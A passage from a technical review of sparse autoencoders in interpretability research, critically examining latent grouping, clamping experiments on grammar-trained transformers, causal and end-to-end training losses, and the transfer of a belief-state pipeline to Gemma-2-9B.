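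### Grouping latents after training

If a dictionary spreads a belief over many latents, one solution is to group the latents after training, as Levinson did. Researchers can then use existing dictionaries, change the grouping method without retraining, and leave variables that really are one-dimensional ungrouped. They also don't have to decide in advance how many dimensions a variable has.

Finding the right groups is difficult. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity between latents in Llama, using three latents each for colours, days and temperature. Neither the cosine similarity of decoder directions nor the correlation of activation values separated the three groups. Two measures based on which latents are active together worked best. One was the probability that one latent is active given that another is. The other came from an Ising model, a statistical model from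 physics that estimates how strongly each pair of latents is linked after accounting for all the others. Links are positive between latents that capture a shape together and negative between tiles that exclude one another, so a strong link of either sign suggests that two latents belong together.

This is a reason for caution about Levinson's pipeline, which groups latents by their decoder directions, but nine latents are a small sample. K-subspace clustering also uses more information than pairwise similarity. It can group two perpendicular directions, whose similarity is zero, with five others that lie in the same plane. It should therefore work fairly well when many latents tile the triangle finely, but it would do poorly when two latents capture the triangle perfectly, because any two directions span a plane and their geometry doesn't show which two belong together.

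Levinson's five-part process would be good for comparing the two approaches. Its components are independent, so latents that respond to different components should be active together only as often as expected by chance. Latents that tile the same triangle should not be active together. Latents that merge several components would make this pattern less clear, which is also why Bhalla and colleagues describe grouping as a workaround.

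### Using subspaces as the units

Ray and colleagues argue instead for a dictionary whose units have several dimensions, based on the structure of training data. When the data is a mixture of sources, the ideal belief has a block of entries for each source, and the blocks for unlikely sources shrink towards zero. With 100 sources of three hidden states each, the full belief has 300 entries. Once the context has made one source nearly certain, only that source's three entries can be far from zero, and usually all three are. Ray and colleagues call this structure "sparse dense subspaces", because few blocks are active but every dimension within an active block matters.

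Ray and colleagues' trained transformer is consistent with this. When they kept only contexts in which one of the two sources was clearly more likely, the activations filled fewer dimensions. However, they fitted no dictionary, and the sparsity appears only after the context has given some evidence about the source. At the start of a sequence with 100 equally likely sources, all the blocks are active. They also point out that real sources overlap, and that separate blocks make little sense when sources come from a continuous range, such as coins with every possible bias.

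Block-sparse featurizers are a family of dictionary methods that decompose activations into multidimensional subspaces instead of single directions. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun report that most concepts in the vision models they studied were multidimensional. The accompanying paper, *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), is also about visual concepts, so neither work shows how well these methods recover a known belief state.

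In the triangle example, using blocks would remove the reward for tiling. If the sparsity limit counts blocks, a single two-dimensional block can exactly reconstruct a belief at a corner or in the middle, and both use the same share of the limit. But the experimenter has to choose the block size. Two dimensions are right for one Mess3 process. For a mixture of two, the belief has five dimensions early in the sequence and close to two once it is clear which process is generating the sequence.

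Blocks also don't solve the problem of parallel processes. In the five-part process, a dictionary with five active two-dimensional blocks could reconstruct all the beliefs perfectly, but it could do so equally well after any rotation of the ten-dimensional space the blocks share. The loss would therefore not favor the true planes over planes that mix the components. Finding the true planes would require another criterion, such as the statistical independence of the blocks.

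Testing on both kinds of process would be useful because subspace units should have a clear advantage on the mixture, at least late in each sequence, while grouped one-dimensional latents might do as well or better on the parallel processes. A fair comparison would give both dictionaries the same number of active values, counting a block of two as two, and would score both against a penalised probe and the current sub-token.

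## Testing whether a matched latent changes the model's output

A latent can match a generating variable almost perfectly and still have no effect on the transformer's output. Menon and colleagues tested this by clamping latents from Expr and the English grammar, and the output did not change.

### Clamping one latent

Their dictionary sits between the transformer's two blocks. The procedure is:

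1. Run the first block and encode its output at every position as latent values.
2. Set one latent to a chosen value at every position and leave the other latents alone.
3. Decode the result and pass it to the second block in place of the original activations.
4. Sample a token, add it to the string, and repeat until the string ends.
5. Measure the finished strings.

The chosen values lie between −M and M, where M is the latent's largest absolute value over 1,280 strings. The range includes negative values in case the latent works in the opposite direction to its description.

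In Expr, the clamped latent is the one that is active when exactly one expression is missing. If the model relied on it, a high value should make the string stop after one more expression, and a low value should make it run on or stop at once. Menon and colleagues gave the model four unfinished strings and counted the expressions it added:

| Expressions needed | Added at −M | Added at 0 | Added at M |
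|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In English, Menon and colleagues clamped the adjective latent at eleven evenly spaced values and had the model generate text from scratch. Only a noun can follow an adjective, so a high value should produce more nouns. Neither the frequencies of the six word classes nor the share of grammatical strings visibly changed. Clamping the latents for verbs, adverbs and conjunctions had no effect either. They conclude that the counter latent is "only correlational in nature".

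The Expr evidence is weak. Even if the twelve outcomes were independent, they would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a clamp that changes the count 22% of the time. The count is also an insensitive measure, because every valid completion adds exactly the number of expressions needed. A clamp that raised the probability of stopping early from 0.1% to 1% would be visible in the next-token probabilities but almost never in four strings.

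The counter latent is also a poor choice for this test. A counter value of 1 matters to an ideal predictor only one step later, when the second block would have to attend to it. The second block doesn't need to do so if the first block already marks the last token of a complete expression, and one of the L1 dictionaries contained a latent for that token. Clamping this last-token latent would be a fairer test, since a low value should make the model generate tokens past the end of the expression. Menon and colleagues don't report this test, or any such test for the Dyck-2 latents.

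### Other latents carry the same information

"Only correlational" could mean that this latent doesn't affect the model's output or that the model doesn't use the variable at all. For adjectives, the experiment shows that the model does use the variable.

When the adjective latent is 0 everywhere, the model still generates adjectives and follows them with nouns. This requires the second block to have information identifying the current word as an adjective. Earlier positions can't provide it, and the block receives only the dictionary's reconstruction, not the original activation. The information must therefore come from other latents at the same position, possibly ones for single adjectives, which a dictionary this wide has room for.

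The same argument is weaker for Expr, because the second block could count the missing expressions again from the arity of the earlier tokens. The other latents therefore don't have to contain the counter.

Redundancy explains why removing a latent has no visible effect, but it doesn't fully explain why adding one has none. Suppose that being an adjective raises the model's score for nouns by 6 nats, and that 15 latents contribute equally to this. If nouns would otherwise have a probability of 10%, clamping one latent on raises it to 14%, and clamping all 15 on raises it to 98%. Clamping one latent off after a real adjective lowers the probability from 98% to 97%. An experimenter could easily miss that drop, but the rise from 10% to 14% should be visible in a large enough sample. Menon and colleagues saw no effect at high values, which suggests that the latent's own direction has very little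 influence, at least at the sizes they tried.

Steering experiments on large language models also support clamping latents in groups. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) kept the number of latents fixed but replaced some of the highest-scoring ones with latents whose decoder directions resembled those of the top latents. With one scoring method, this raised the success rate for making Llama-2-7B's text less toxic from 80.8% to 85.3%. Most of the other gains were one or two points.

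### When the clamp itself is at fault

The clamp may be too small. The listed adjective latent comes from a dictionary that keeps 128 latents active. If these contributed equally and at right angles to one another, each contribution would be only about 9% as long as the activation. The counter latent's dictionary keeps 16 active, which gives 25% under the same assumptions, so a small clamp is a less convincing explanation there.

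Some of the clamp values also produce activations that never occur naturally. Five of the eleven values are negative, which a ReLU latent never is. At high values, a noun's activation contains the adjective latent at full strength together with all of its usual noun latents.

Clamping every position at once causes a further problem when the latent affects which positions attention selects. A latent with the same value everywhere adds the same amount to every attention score, which leaves the attention weights unchanged (approximately, because of layer normalisation). The clamp can therefore remove a mark from one position but can't create a false one, which requires clamping a single position.

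Finally, the later layers may read a different direction from the one the latent writes to. Searching for latents by what activates them could make this more likely. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that latents in a large language model rarely both track particular input tokens and promote the corresponding output tokens. In a testbed, the experimenter can also start from the output by clamping each of the 1,024 latents in turn, ranking them by how much they raise the probability of a noun, and then checking which variables they match.

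### Experiments that separate the explanations

A useful starting point is an intervention that should certainly work, such as replacing the whole activation at a verb with one from an adjective. This gives the largest effect the experimenter can expect. The next step is to move the activation along a probe direction u,

h′ = h + s·u,

where s is the difference between the two classes' average positions along u. The experimenter then makes a shift of the same length with the whole group of correlated latents, and with the single best latent. The results narrow down the cause:

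| What changes the output | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The full replacement only | Later layers read something that the probe and the matched latents both miss |
| The probe direction, but not the latents | The latents follow the variable without writing to the direction in use |
| The group, but no single latent | Several latents carry the same information |
| The single latent, but only at this larger size | The original clamp was too small |

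Emneby and colleagues found that an unpenalised probe can rely on directions that have almost no effect on the output, so a penalised probe or the difference between the class averages is safer.

Sharma and colleagues use h′ = h − αPh to remove a variable instead of changing it. P projects h onto one or more directions chosen with a probe, and α = 1 removes that component completely. In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) removed one such direction for stack depth, and the model's accuracy on whole sequences fell to nearly 0%. This is good evidence that later computation depends on that direction, although whole-sequence accuracy, like string validity, can exaggerate small errors. Removing a random direction with the same variance provides a baseline.

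A null result from removing one direction is much harder to interpret. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that this kind of ablation can't establish whether a model needs a variable. Its title suggests fitting a new probe to the altered activations. If the new probe can still decode the variable, the intervention removed only one copy. With a dictionary, the experimenter can clamp more latents until a newly fitted probe does no better than chance, then measure the output.

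*Refit the Probe* also gives a reason to expect that a clearly readable variable has some use. In transformers trained to predict only the depth of Dyck-2 strings, a probe for the type of bracket at the top of the stack was at most 57% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The inputs determine both variables, but the task required only depth.

### Latents that matter to one reader and not another

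*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of this kind, on a transformer trained on data from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. The model summarises each event in a vector of 256 numbers, and a small network called a head predicts the neutrino's direction from this vector alone, so no information can bypass an intervention on the vector. The dictionary also reconstructs the vector almost perfectly.

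One latent reliably identifies bright events with little noise. Setting it to zero changed the direction error by 0.034°, about the same as the 0.024° for unrelated latents that were active equally often. Replacing the whole vector with its average moved the prediction by 56°. Zeroing a family of 194 latents that follow event quality also had no effect in three of four dictionaries, so redundancy does not explain the single latent's lack of effect. In the fourth dictionary, the family included a latent that was essential for reconstruction. Writing the values of clean events into noisy ones, while removing the latents typical of noisy events, didn't change the prediction either.

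Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained another head on the same vectors to predict the size of the direction error. This head did depend on the latent for bright, clean events. So a latent can represent its variable well and still have no effect, because the component that reads it doesn't use it. In a grammar model, the second block reads the latent, and it needs only information that helps predict the next tokens.

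In the same study, setting another latent to zero increased the direction error by 15.0° on bright, clean events. This latent rises with brightness on average, but raising it above its natural value also made the predictions worse. The head works best when the latent stays near its usual value, and increasing it does not act as a signal of greater brightness. A large effect isn't enough to confirm a label, because the output also has to change in the direction the label predicts. This is why the prediction that nouns follow adjectives makes a good test.

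### A loss that rewards predictable effects

Menon and colleagues responded to their null results by changing how they trained the dictionary. They added a third term, the causal loss, with its own weight β:

total loss = reconstruction + α × sparsity + β × causal loss

For two tokens in the same string with latent vectors l₁ and l₂, the causal loss is the mean squared difference between

g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) and λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂).

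Here g maps a latent vector to next-token scores through the decoder, the second block and the final linear map. λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Mixing the latents of two tokens should give the same result as mixing their outputs. Each token's partner is the token with the nearest latent vector, anywhere in the string. The idea comes from work on video, where neighbouring frames share most of their content and so provide weak supervision without labels.

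The causal loss penalises nonlinearity in how the output depends on the latent, but it doesn't directly penalise latents that do nothing. Suppose a single latent is 0 for one token and 2 for the other, and λ is 0.5, so the mixed latent is 1. If the output score is the square of the latent, the mixed latent gives a score of 1, but mixing the original scores of 0 and 4 gives 2, so the loss is 1. If the score is twice the latent, both results are 2 and the loss is 0. The loss is also 0 if the latent has no effect on the score.

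Choosing the nearest token as the partner weakens the loss further. In the squared example, halving the distance between the two tokens cuts the loss to a sixteenth. The nearest token is also likely to be the same word or another word of the same class, so training may rarely cover the kind of change the experimenter later makes with a clamp.

Even so, the results on English were clearly different. The new dictionaries contained latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, and clamping them had the predicted effects:

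| Latents for | Predicted effect of a high value |
|---|---|
| Adjectives | More nouns |
| Verbs | Fewer verbs, since a verb never directly follows a verb |
| Adverbs | More conjunctions and adverbs, fewer of the other classes |

The comparison with ordinary SAEs isn't entirely fair. In the appendix, Menon and colleagues clamp latents from dictionaries trained with the causal loss in random sets (2 to 15 for adjectives, 2 to 5 for verbs and 2 to 13 for adverbs), but they clamp ordinary latents one at a time. If ordinary dictionaries also spread a word class over many latents, clamping sets of those might have worked too. The number of latents probably isn't the whole explanation, because the main text describes an effect from a single adjective latent in a causal-loss dictionary. Clamping sets of the same size in both kinds of dictionary would show whether the difference remains.

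The share of grammatical strings fell sharply as soon as the word classes shifted noticeably. Menon and colleagues connect this with the known difficulty of separating variables that are correlated in the training data. A simpler explanation is that the clamp applies at every position. If the second block's input marks every word as an adjective, the block will predict a noun after every word, including after nouns, where the grammar forbids one. Clamping a perfect adjective latent would produce the same errors. To test for side effects, the experimenter could clamp the latent only at a verb, which a noun may follow, then release it and check whether the rest of the sentence is grammatical.

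### Why the loss found nothing in Dyck-2 or Expr

The causal loss is zero everywhere only if g is linear (up to a constant), so it favours latents that affect the output nearly linearly. Menon and colleagues argue that such effects pass through the perceptron rather than through attention, whose weights depend on the activations in a strongly nonlinear way. This would explain why the new dictionaries contained latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, the three classes whose possible successors don't depend on their role in the sentence. In Dyck-2 and Expr, where the model has to track a stack or a counter, the new dictionaries had no interpretable latents.

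To check the route, they clamped an adjective latent at its maximum but let the change enter the second block by only one path at a time. They compared the output with the normal run and with the fully clamped run, using KL divergence:

| Path open to the change | Distance from normal run | Distance from clamped run |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the block's output | 0.001 | 1.37 |
| Attention's output only | 0.00009 | 1.38 |
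| Perceptron's output only | 1.29 | 0.0065 |
| Into the perceptron through attention | 1.44 | 0.04 |
| Into the perceptron, bypassing attention | 0.0048 | 1.53 |

The effect clearly leaves through the perceptron, but the last two rows contradict the explanation. According to the text, the change should reach the perceptron directly, but in the printed numbers almost all of it arrives through attention. The two labels may be swapped. If they are correct, attention is not the obstacle assumed in the explanation. This is possible because the clamp shifts every position by the same vector. A weighted average of identical shifts is that same shift, so attention can pass the change on without distorting it.

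The Expr result is also puzzling because the first block's output already marks the last token, as the ordinary L1 dictionary showed, and getting from "this is the last token" to "the string ends" needs no attention. A loss that favours simple routes should have kept that latent. The weight β or the search for matches could instead explain why it was missing, and training with several values of β would be an easy way to check.

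### Training on the output itself

End-to-end training makes the dictionary preserve the model's predictions rather than its activations. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, froze OpenAI's GPT-2 small, inserted the SAE's output into it, and trained the SAE on

KL(output with the SAE, original output) + sparsity penalty.

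An ordinary SAE needed 69 active latents per token, and the end-to-end SAE needed 28, for about the same increase in next-token loss. Many of the ordinary SAE's latents evidently represented details that hardly affect the output.

The reconstruction could produce the right output by a route that the original model doesn't use. The later activations did differ considerably from the original ones, and two training runs with different random seeds learned quite different latents. Braun and colleagues therefore added a penalty for errors in the activations of all later layers. This version needed 37 active latents, kept the later activations close to the originals and learned similar latents with each seed. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as for an ordinary SAE. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports slightly larger gains from training an ordinary SAE first and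 then briefly fine-tuning it on both reconstruction error and KL divergence. This fine-tuning would be easy to try on existing grammar dictionaries.

Unlike the causal loss, this objective doesn't favor linear routes, so a dictionary trained with it should be able to keep a counter that the second block reads through attention. The objective also doesn't reward keeping a variable that the second block ignores. If a probe finds depth in the activations but no latent or group of latents in a well-trained end-to-end dictionary represents it, that suggests the model doesn't use depth. However, the objective doesn't require clamping a latent to have a predictable effect, because training only uses latent values that the encoder produces.

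Latents trained on the output also don't have to match anything a person would list. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained dictionaries only to preserve the predicted neutrino direction, no latent identified bright, clean events much better than chance. Two dictionaries that also had to reconstruct the activations contained such a latent, but it wasn't among the latents that affected the prediction. Those latents matched none of the quantities on the researchers' list. The same could happen with a model trained on a grammar, and the experimenter could then compare the unmatched latents with recent tokens and next-token probabilities.

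In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues group inputs by how the model responds, then learn a small set of coordinates in which changing a single one is enough to move some input from one group to another. On artificial data with two or three known factors, their method scored between 0.89 and 1.0 for separating the factors, while autoencoders without this constraint scored at most 0.54. Their proof assumes that the score of each behaviour is a linear function of the factors, so it builds in much the same preference as the causal loss. The groups also limit what the method can find. In Expr, the natural groups are "the string ends here" and "it continues", which would reveal whether the counter is 0 but not its value.

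## Applying a procedure validated on synthetic data to a language model

Most researchers will care about a procedure that works in a testbed only if it also works on a model trained on ordinary text. Levinson's belief-state pipeline appears to be the only one so far to have been taken all the way from a testbed to such a model. After testing it on the five-part process, Levinson ran it on Google's Gemma-2-9B, where nobody knows in advance which beliefs to expect.

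### Thirteen candidates in Gemma-2-9B

Levinson used a dictionary that Google DeepMind had released for layer 20 of the model. It has 16,384 latents, of which about 68 are active per token. Levinson sorted the decoder directions into 512 groups in one run and 768 in another, then looked for groups whose activity on web text resembled a simplex with at least three vertices. Thirteen groups did, eleven with three vertices and two with four. Each contains between 4 and 26 latents.

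As a control, Levinson shuffled the latents into random groups of the same sizes and applied the same screen. Three random groups passed, compared with 13 real ones. If both kinds were equally likely to pass, at least 13 of the 16 would be real only about 1% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the pipeline finds low-dimensional shapes. But the clustering step already selects for such shapes, so we would expect this result whether or not the model represents beliefs.

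### Five clusters pass and no random one does

Levinson's main test is whether a cluster's mixture coordinates predict the next token better than its best single latent does. The table shows how often they did, over 50 tokens, for the five real clusters that passed at least one version of the test and for the three random clusters. The other eight real clusters failed both versions.

| Cluster | Latents | Wins near the vertices | Wins in the interior | Steering score |
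|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 100% | 100% | not scored |
| 512_229 | 22 | 100% | 58% | not scored |
| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | 84% | not scored |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | 100% | not scored |
| 768_596 | 6 | 98% | 16% | 0.419 |
| Random, 512_138 | 51 | 0% | 0% | 0.358 |
| Random, 512_345 | 47 | 6% | 0% | 0.150 |
| Random, 768_310 | 17 | 22% | 0% | 0.272 |

Three clusters pass near the vertices and four in the interior, which makes five in all because two pass both. One caption in the paper states that a random cluster passes in the interior, but the p-values printed below it are 1.00 for all three, and the text agrees with the p-values. (The paper also gives slightly different near-vertex figures for two of the random clusters in another table.)

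Five of the thirteen real clusters passed, and none of the three random ones did. Levinson calls this the central result, but three random clusters are too few to support it. If real and random clusters were equally likely to pass, all five passes would still fall among the real clusters 29% of the time. Two of the random clusters are also about twice as large as any real one, so their coordinates had to beat the best of many more latents.

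The tiny p-values don't help much. The test gives a value below 10⁻¹⁵ whenever the coordinates win on all 50 tokens, but it assumes those tokens are independent. They clearly aren't, since ten of the thirteen real clusters won near the vertices on either every token or none.

### What the passing clusters contain

The paper's appendix lists which latents are active at each vertex for some of the clusters. In cluster 768_596, a different latent supplies at least 97% of the cluster's activity at each vertex. Three separate categories would produce the same pattern, and they can pass the test near the vertices without any mixture. The coordinates would then add nothing in the interior, where this cluster's coordinates had a mean R² of −0.003, compared with 0.093 for the best latent.

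In 512_229, the same latent supplies almost all the activity at two of the three vertices, so those two must differ mainly in how strongly that latent is active. AANet's coordinates can be a curved function of this strength, while the single-latent regression can only fit a straight line. The coordinates could therefore outperform it even if there is no mixture. Fitting a curve in the single-latent regression would test this.

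The best candidate is 512_181, whose coordinates had a higher R² than the best single latent on every token in both versions. Near the vertices, the mean R² was 0.612 for the coordinates and 0.539 for the latent. In the interior, it was 0.235 and 0.160. Levinson points out that this could reflect a real variable that is hard to name, or just 26 latents that together cover several distinctions. A triangle also has two free coordinates while a latent has one value, so comparing the coordinates with the best pair of latents would be fairer.

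### Steering, and a vertex nobody can identify

For the steering test, Levinson added a vector pointing towards a target vertex to the residual stream and let Gemma continue the text. Another language model, Qwen-2.5-72B, judged whether the continuation matched the description of that vertex. Levinson defines the score as an average over three kinds of intervention and three strengths, but the published table gives the best kind and strength for each cluster.

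The scores hardly separate real clusters from random ones. Levinson scored eight real clusters, which averaged 0.28, while the random ones averaged 0.26. Only cluster 768_596 (0.419) scored higher than the best random cluster (0.358).

Levinson highlights 768_596 because it is the only cluster with both a predictive advantage and a high steering score. However, the other four clusters with a predictive advantage were not tested for steering, because Qwen identified too few of their vertices in ordinary text. So 768_596 was the only cluster that could have had both, and one of the eight clusters scored for steering had to rank first.

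The cluster's three vertices supposedly stand for third-person, first-person and second-person text. Qwen recognised the second-person vertex in only 6.9% of unsteered samples, although 78% of the near-vertex samples are near that vertex. Levinson calls it a phantom vertex and suspects that it is a common default state. Without it, the cluster has one axis with two identifiable ends. Levinson had excluded two-vertex shapes from the search because they can't be told apart from an ordinary linear feature.

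Even the two remaining vertex descriptions, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, are doubtful. GPT-4o-mini had separately labelled the latent behind the "third-person" vertex as responding to programming terms, and the one behind the "first-person" vertex as responding to charities and donations.

### What the move took away

Gemma has no list of hidden variables and no exact belief to score against, so next-token probabilities were used in place of the belief and other models' labels in place of the variable. Levinson acknowledges that the results don't confirm that Gemma tracks beliefs, and argues that confirming this will require data sets with reliable labels.

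The procedure also changed. In the testbed, Levinson used the true beliefs to pick the best of many dictionaries. The Gemma experiment used one layer and one ready-made dictionary of a different type, with no way to tell whether its settings were good. The toy results therefore support a version of the pipeline that nobody can run on Gemma. It would have been fairer to fix the toy settings without looking at the beliefs and report the resulting R².

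### Keeping a known belief in a more realistic model

One way to test a more realistic model and still know the exact belief is to prompt a pretrained language model with sequences from a hidden Markov model. Dai and colleagues did this with Qwen-3-1.7B and could read the ideal belief almost perfectly with a linear probe from layer 1 onwards. Levinson's pipeline could be run in the same way on Gemma, with the same dictionary, using prompts filled with Mess3 tokens. A failure would be hard to interpret, since a dictionary trained on ordinary text may have no latents for such sequences, but a success would be the first direct evidence that the pipeline works in a large model.

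The experimenter would still have to check that the model uses the belief. In OLMo-2-1B, another pretrained model, a probe also read the belief well, but Dai and colleagues could not steer the model's predictions even by replacing the whole activation at a position.

Another option is Jerpelea's transformer, which was trained on ordinary-looking text with a planted eight-state variable. A probe on this model identifies the correct state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer. Jerpelea didn't fit a dictionary to the model, so whether one would recover the planted variable is unknown, but it would be fairly easy to test.

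Beliefs in a language model may also have a different shape from those in the testbeds. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions matched the distribution, and its activations for means from 300 to 700 lay on a curve. Moving an activation in a straight line from one end of the curve towards the other produced predictions centred on 500 but much too spread out, while moving it along the curve kept the spread closer to the correct value.

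Levinson's steering also adds a straight vector, at up to 20 times its basic length, so some of the low scores could come from pushing activations outside the region that Gemma normally uses. The comparison is loose, because a continuously varying mean isn't a choice among three states.

### Reasons to trust a testbed's verdict

Menon and colleagues expect their results to hold at scale. They point to the power law in dictionary width and to their successful clamps, which made the output ungrammatical, much as steering a large language model can make its text less coherent. These similarities are reassuring but could have other explanations. Many quite different systems follow power laws, and the loss of grammar may have come from clamping every position at once.

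A better argument is that failure on an easy case is informative. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make this argument about artificial vectors, which don't come from a trained model, but it also applies to models trained on grammars. If a dictionary can't reveal a counter in a two-block transformer that learned only prefix arithmetic, we have little reason to expect it to reveal a subtler variable in Gemma.

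We can expect a procedure that fails on the testbed to fail on a language model only if the testbed is easier in the respect that caused the failure. Most of the latents that Menon and colleagues matched come from dictionaries with 128 active latents for 128 coordinates. The Gemma dictionary keeps about 68 active for roughly 3,600 coordinates. If a clamp had no effect because the other 127 latents carried the same information, we can't assume that the same would happen in the Gemma dictionary. The five-part process is also harder than ordinary text in one way, because all five beliefs matter at every token.

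Experiments on formal grammars show that a latent can match a variable almost perfectly without affecting the output, so researchers can't treat a match in a larger model as evidence of an effect. These experiments don't show how often this happens in larger models.

### Reasons for doubt

Even the English grammar has only sixty words, none of them ambiguous. Its rules apply independently, while in real text topic, style and grammar vary together. A language model has to track far more variables, and each explains only a little of its activity. Jerpelea's planted variable, for example, contributes only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence per token. A dictionary for Gemma would lose very little by omitting such a variable, whereas depth is a large part of what a model of Dyck-2 has to represent.

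Menon and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that dictionaries find interpretable features more easily in data for a single task than in the full range of natural text. They think their languages avoid this difficulty because a whole formal language varies about as much as a single task does in English. If so, success on a formal language is a poor guide to success on web text.

The two settings may also produce different faults. In a small grammar, a wide dictionary has more latents than it needs and can use many of them for one variable. Dictionaries for language models probably have fewer latents than the model has features, so they should miss and merge more variables.

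### Which failures appeared in language models

Results from the testbeds suggested that dictionaries would be sensitive to their settings, have weak effects on the output, and fragment variables. Research from 2025 and 2026 on large models supports all three predictions to some extent, though the details differ.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of training data for dictionaries on three language models and compared each dictionary with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the latents closely matched a latent in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference much earlier. The dictionary's settings often determined whether reconstructions were usable at all in the grammars, but in language models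 they seem to affect mainly which latents the dictionary learns, which is harder to notice.

Steering with a dictionary direction can have a weak effect on a model's output. In a comparison that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards a chosen output language scored 84.5 with a direction taken directly from the activations and 42.3 with one taken from a dictionary. The two methods used different layers, so the dictionary may not explain the whole gap. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that dictionaries with parts held at or near random values scored 0.73 on a test of targeted edits, and fully trained ones scored 0.72. One of these controls is only partly random, since its directions could move far enough from their starting points to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a real feature. Even so, a successful edit is poor evidence that the dictionary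 has found the right directions.

The strongest form of the testbed result, that clamping has no effect, clearly doesn't generalise. Menon and colleagues themselves mention that clamping a latent in Anthropic's Claude made the model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge.

The prediction of fragmentation has held up best. The fragmented shapes that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B came from dictionaries that each explained more than 85% of the variance, so poor reconstruction is not the reason. How each dictionary divided the days of the week also depended on its encoder. TopK latents separated the days by angle and L1 latents by flat boundaries, as *Projecting Assumptions* had predicted and found in artificial clusters. More data apparently does not solve the problem, because Ghosh and colleagues found that it did not consistently reduce absorption.

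Bhalla and colleagues also made their transfer easier to believe by including a test in the language model where they already knew roughly what to expect. After trying their method for grouping latents on artificial shapes, they checked that it found temperature and colour in Llama. They then presented a new structure, which seems to represent uncertainty in scientific measurements. Levinson's search in Gemma did not include this intermediate check.

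### A checklist for reporting a transfer

1. List everything that changed between the testbed and the language model, including the type of dictionary, its sparsity and the layer. Rerun the testbed with settings chosen without the answer key.
2. Include a case in the language model where the answer is known, such as the days of the week or a hidden Markov model in the prompt.
3. Use enough random groups, matched in size to the real ones. If none of 3 passes, the true pass rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. It takes 59 without a pass to bring that below 5%.
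4. Repeat the analysis on a dictionary with random directions and on an untrained model.
5. Give the number of clusters, settings and interventions tried, and the average result as well as the best.
6. When another model supplies the labels, report how often it recognises them in unsteered text, and have people check a sample.
7. When changing latents from z to z′, add only the difference D(z′ − z) to the original activation, as Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend, so that reconstruction error doesn't pass for an effect. Compare the result with a random change of the same size.
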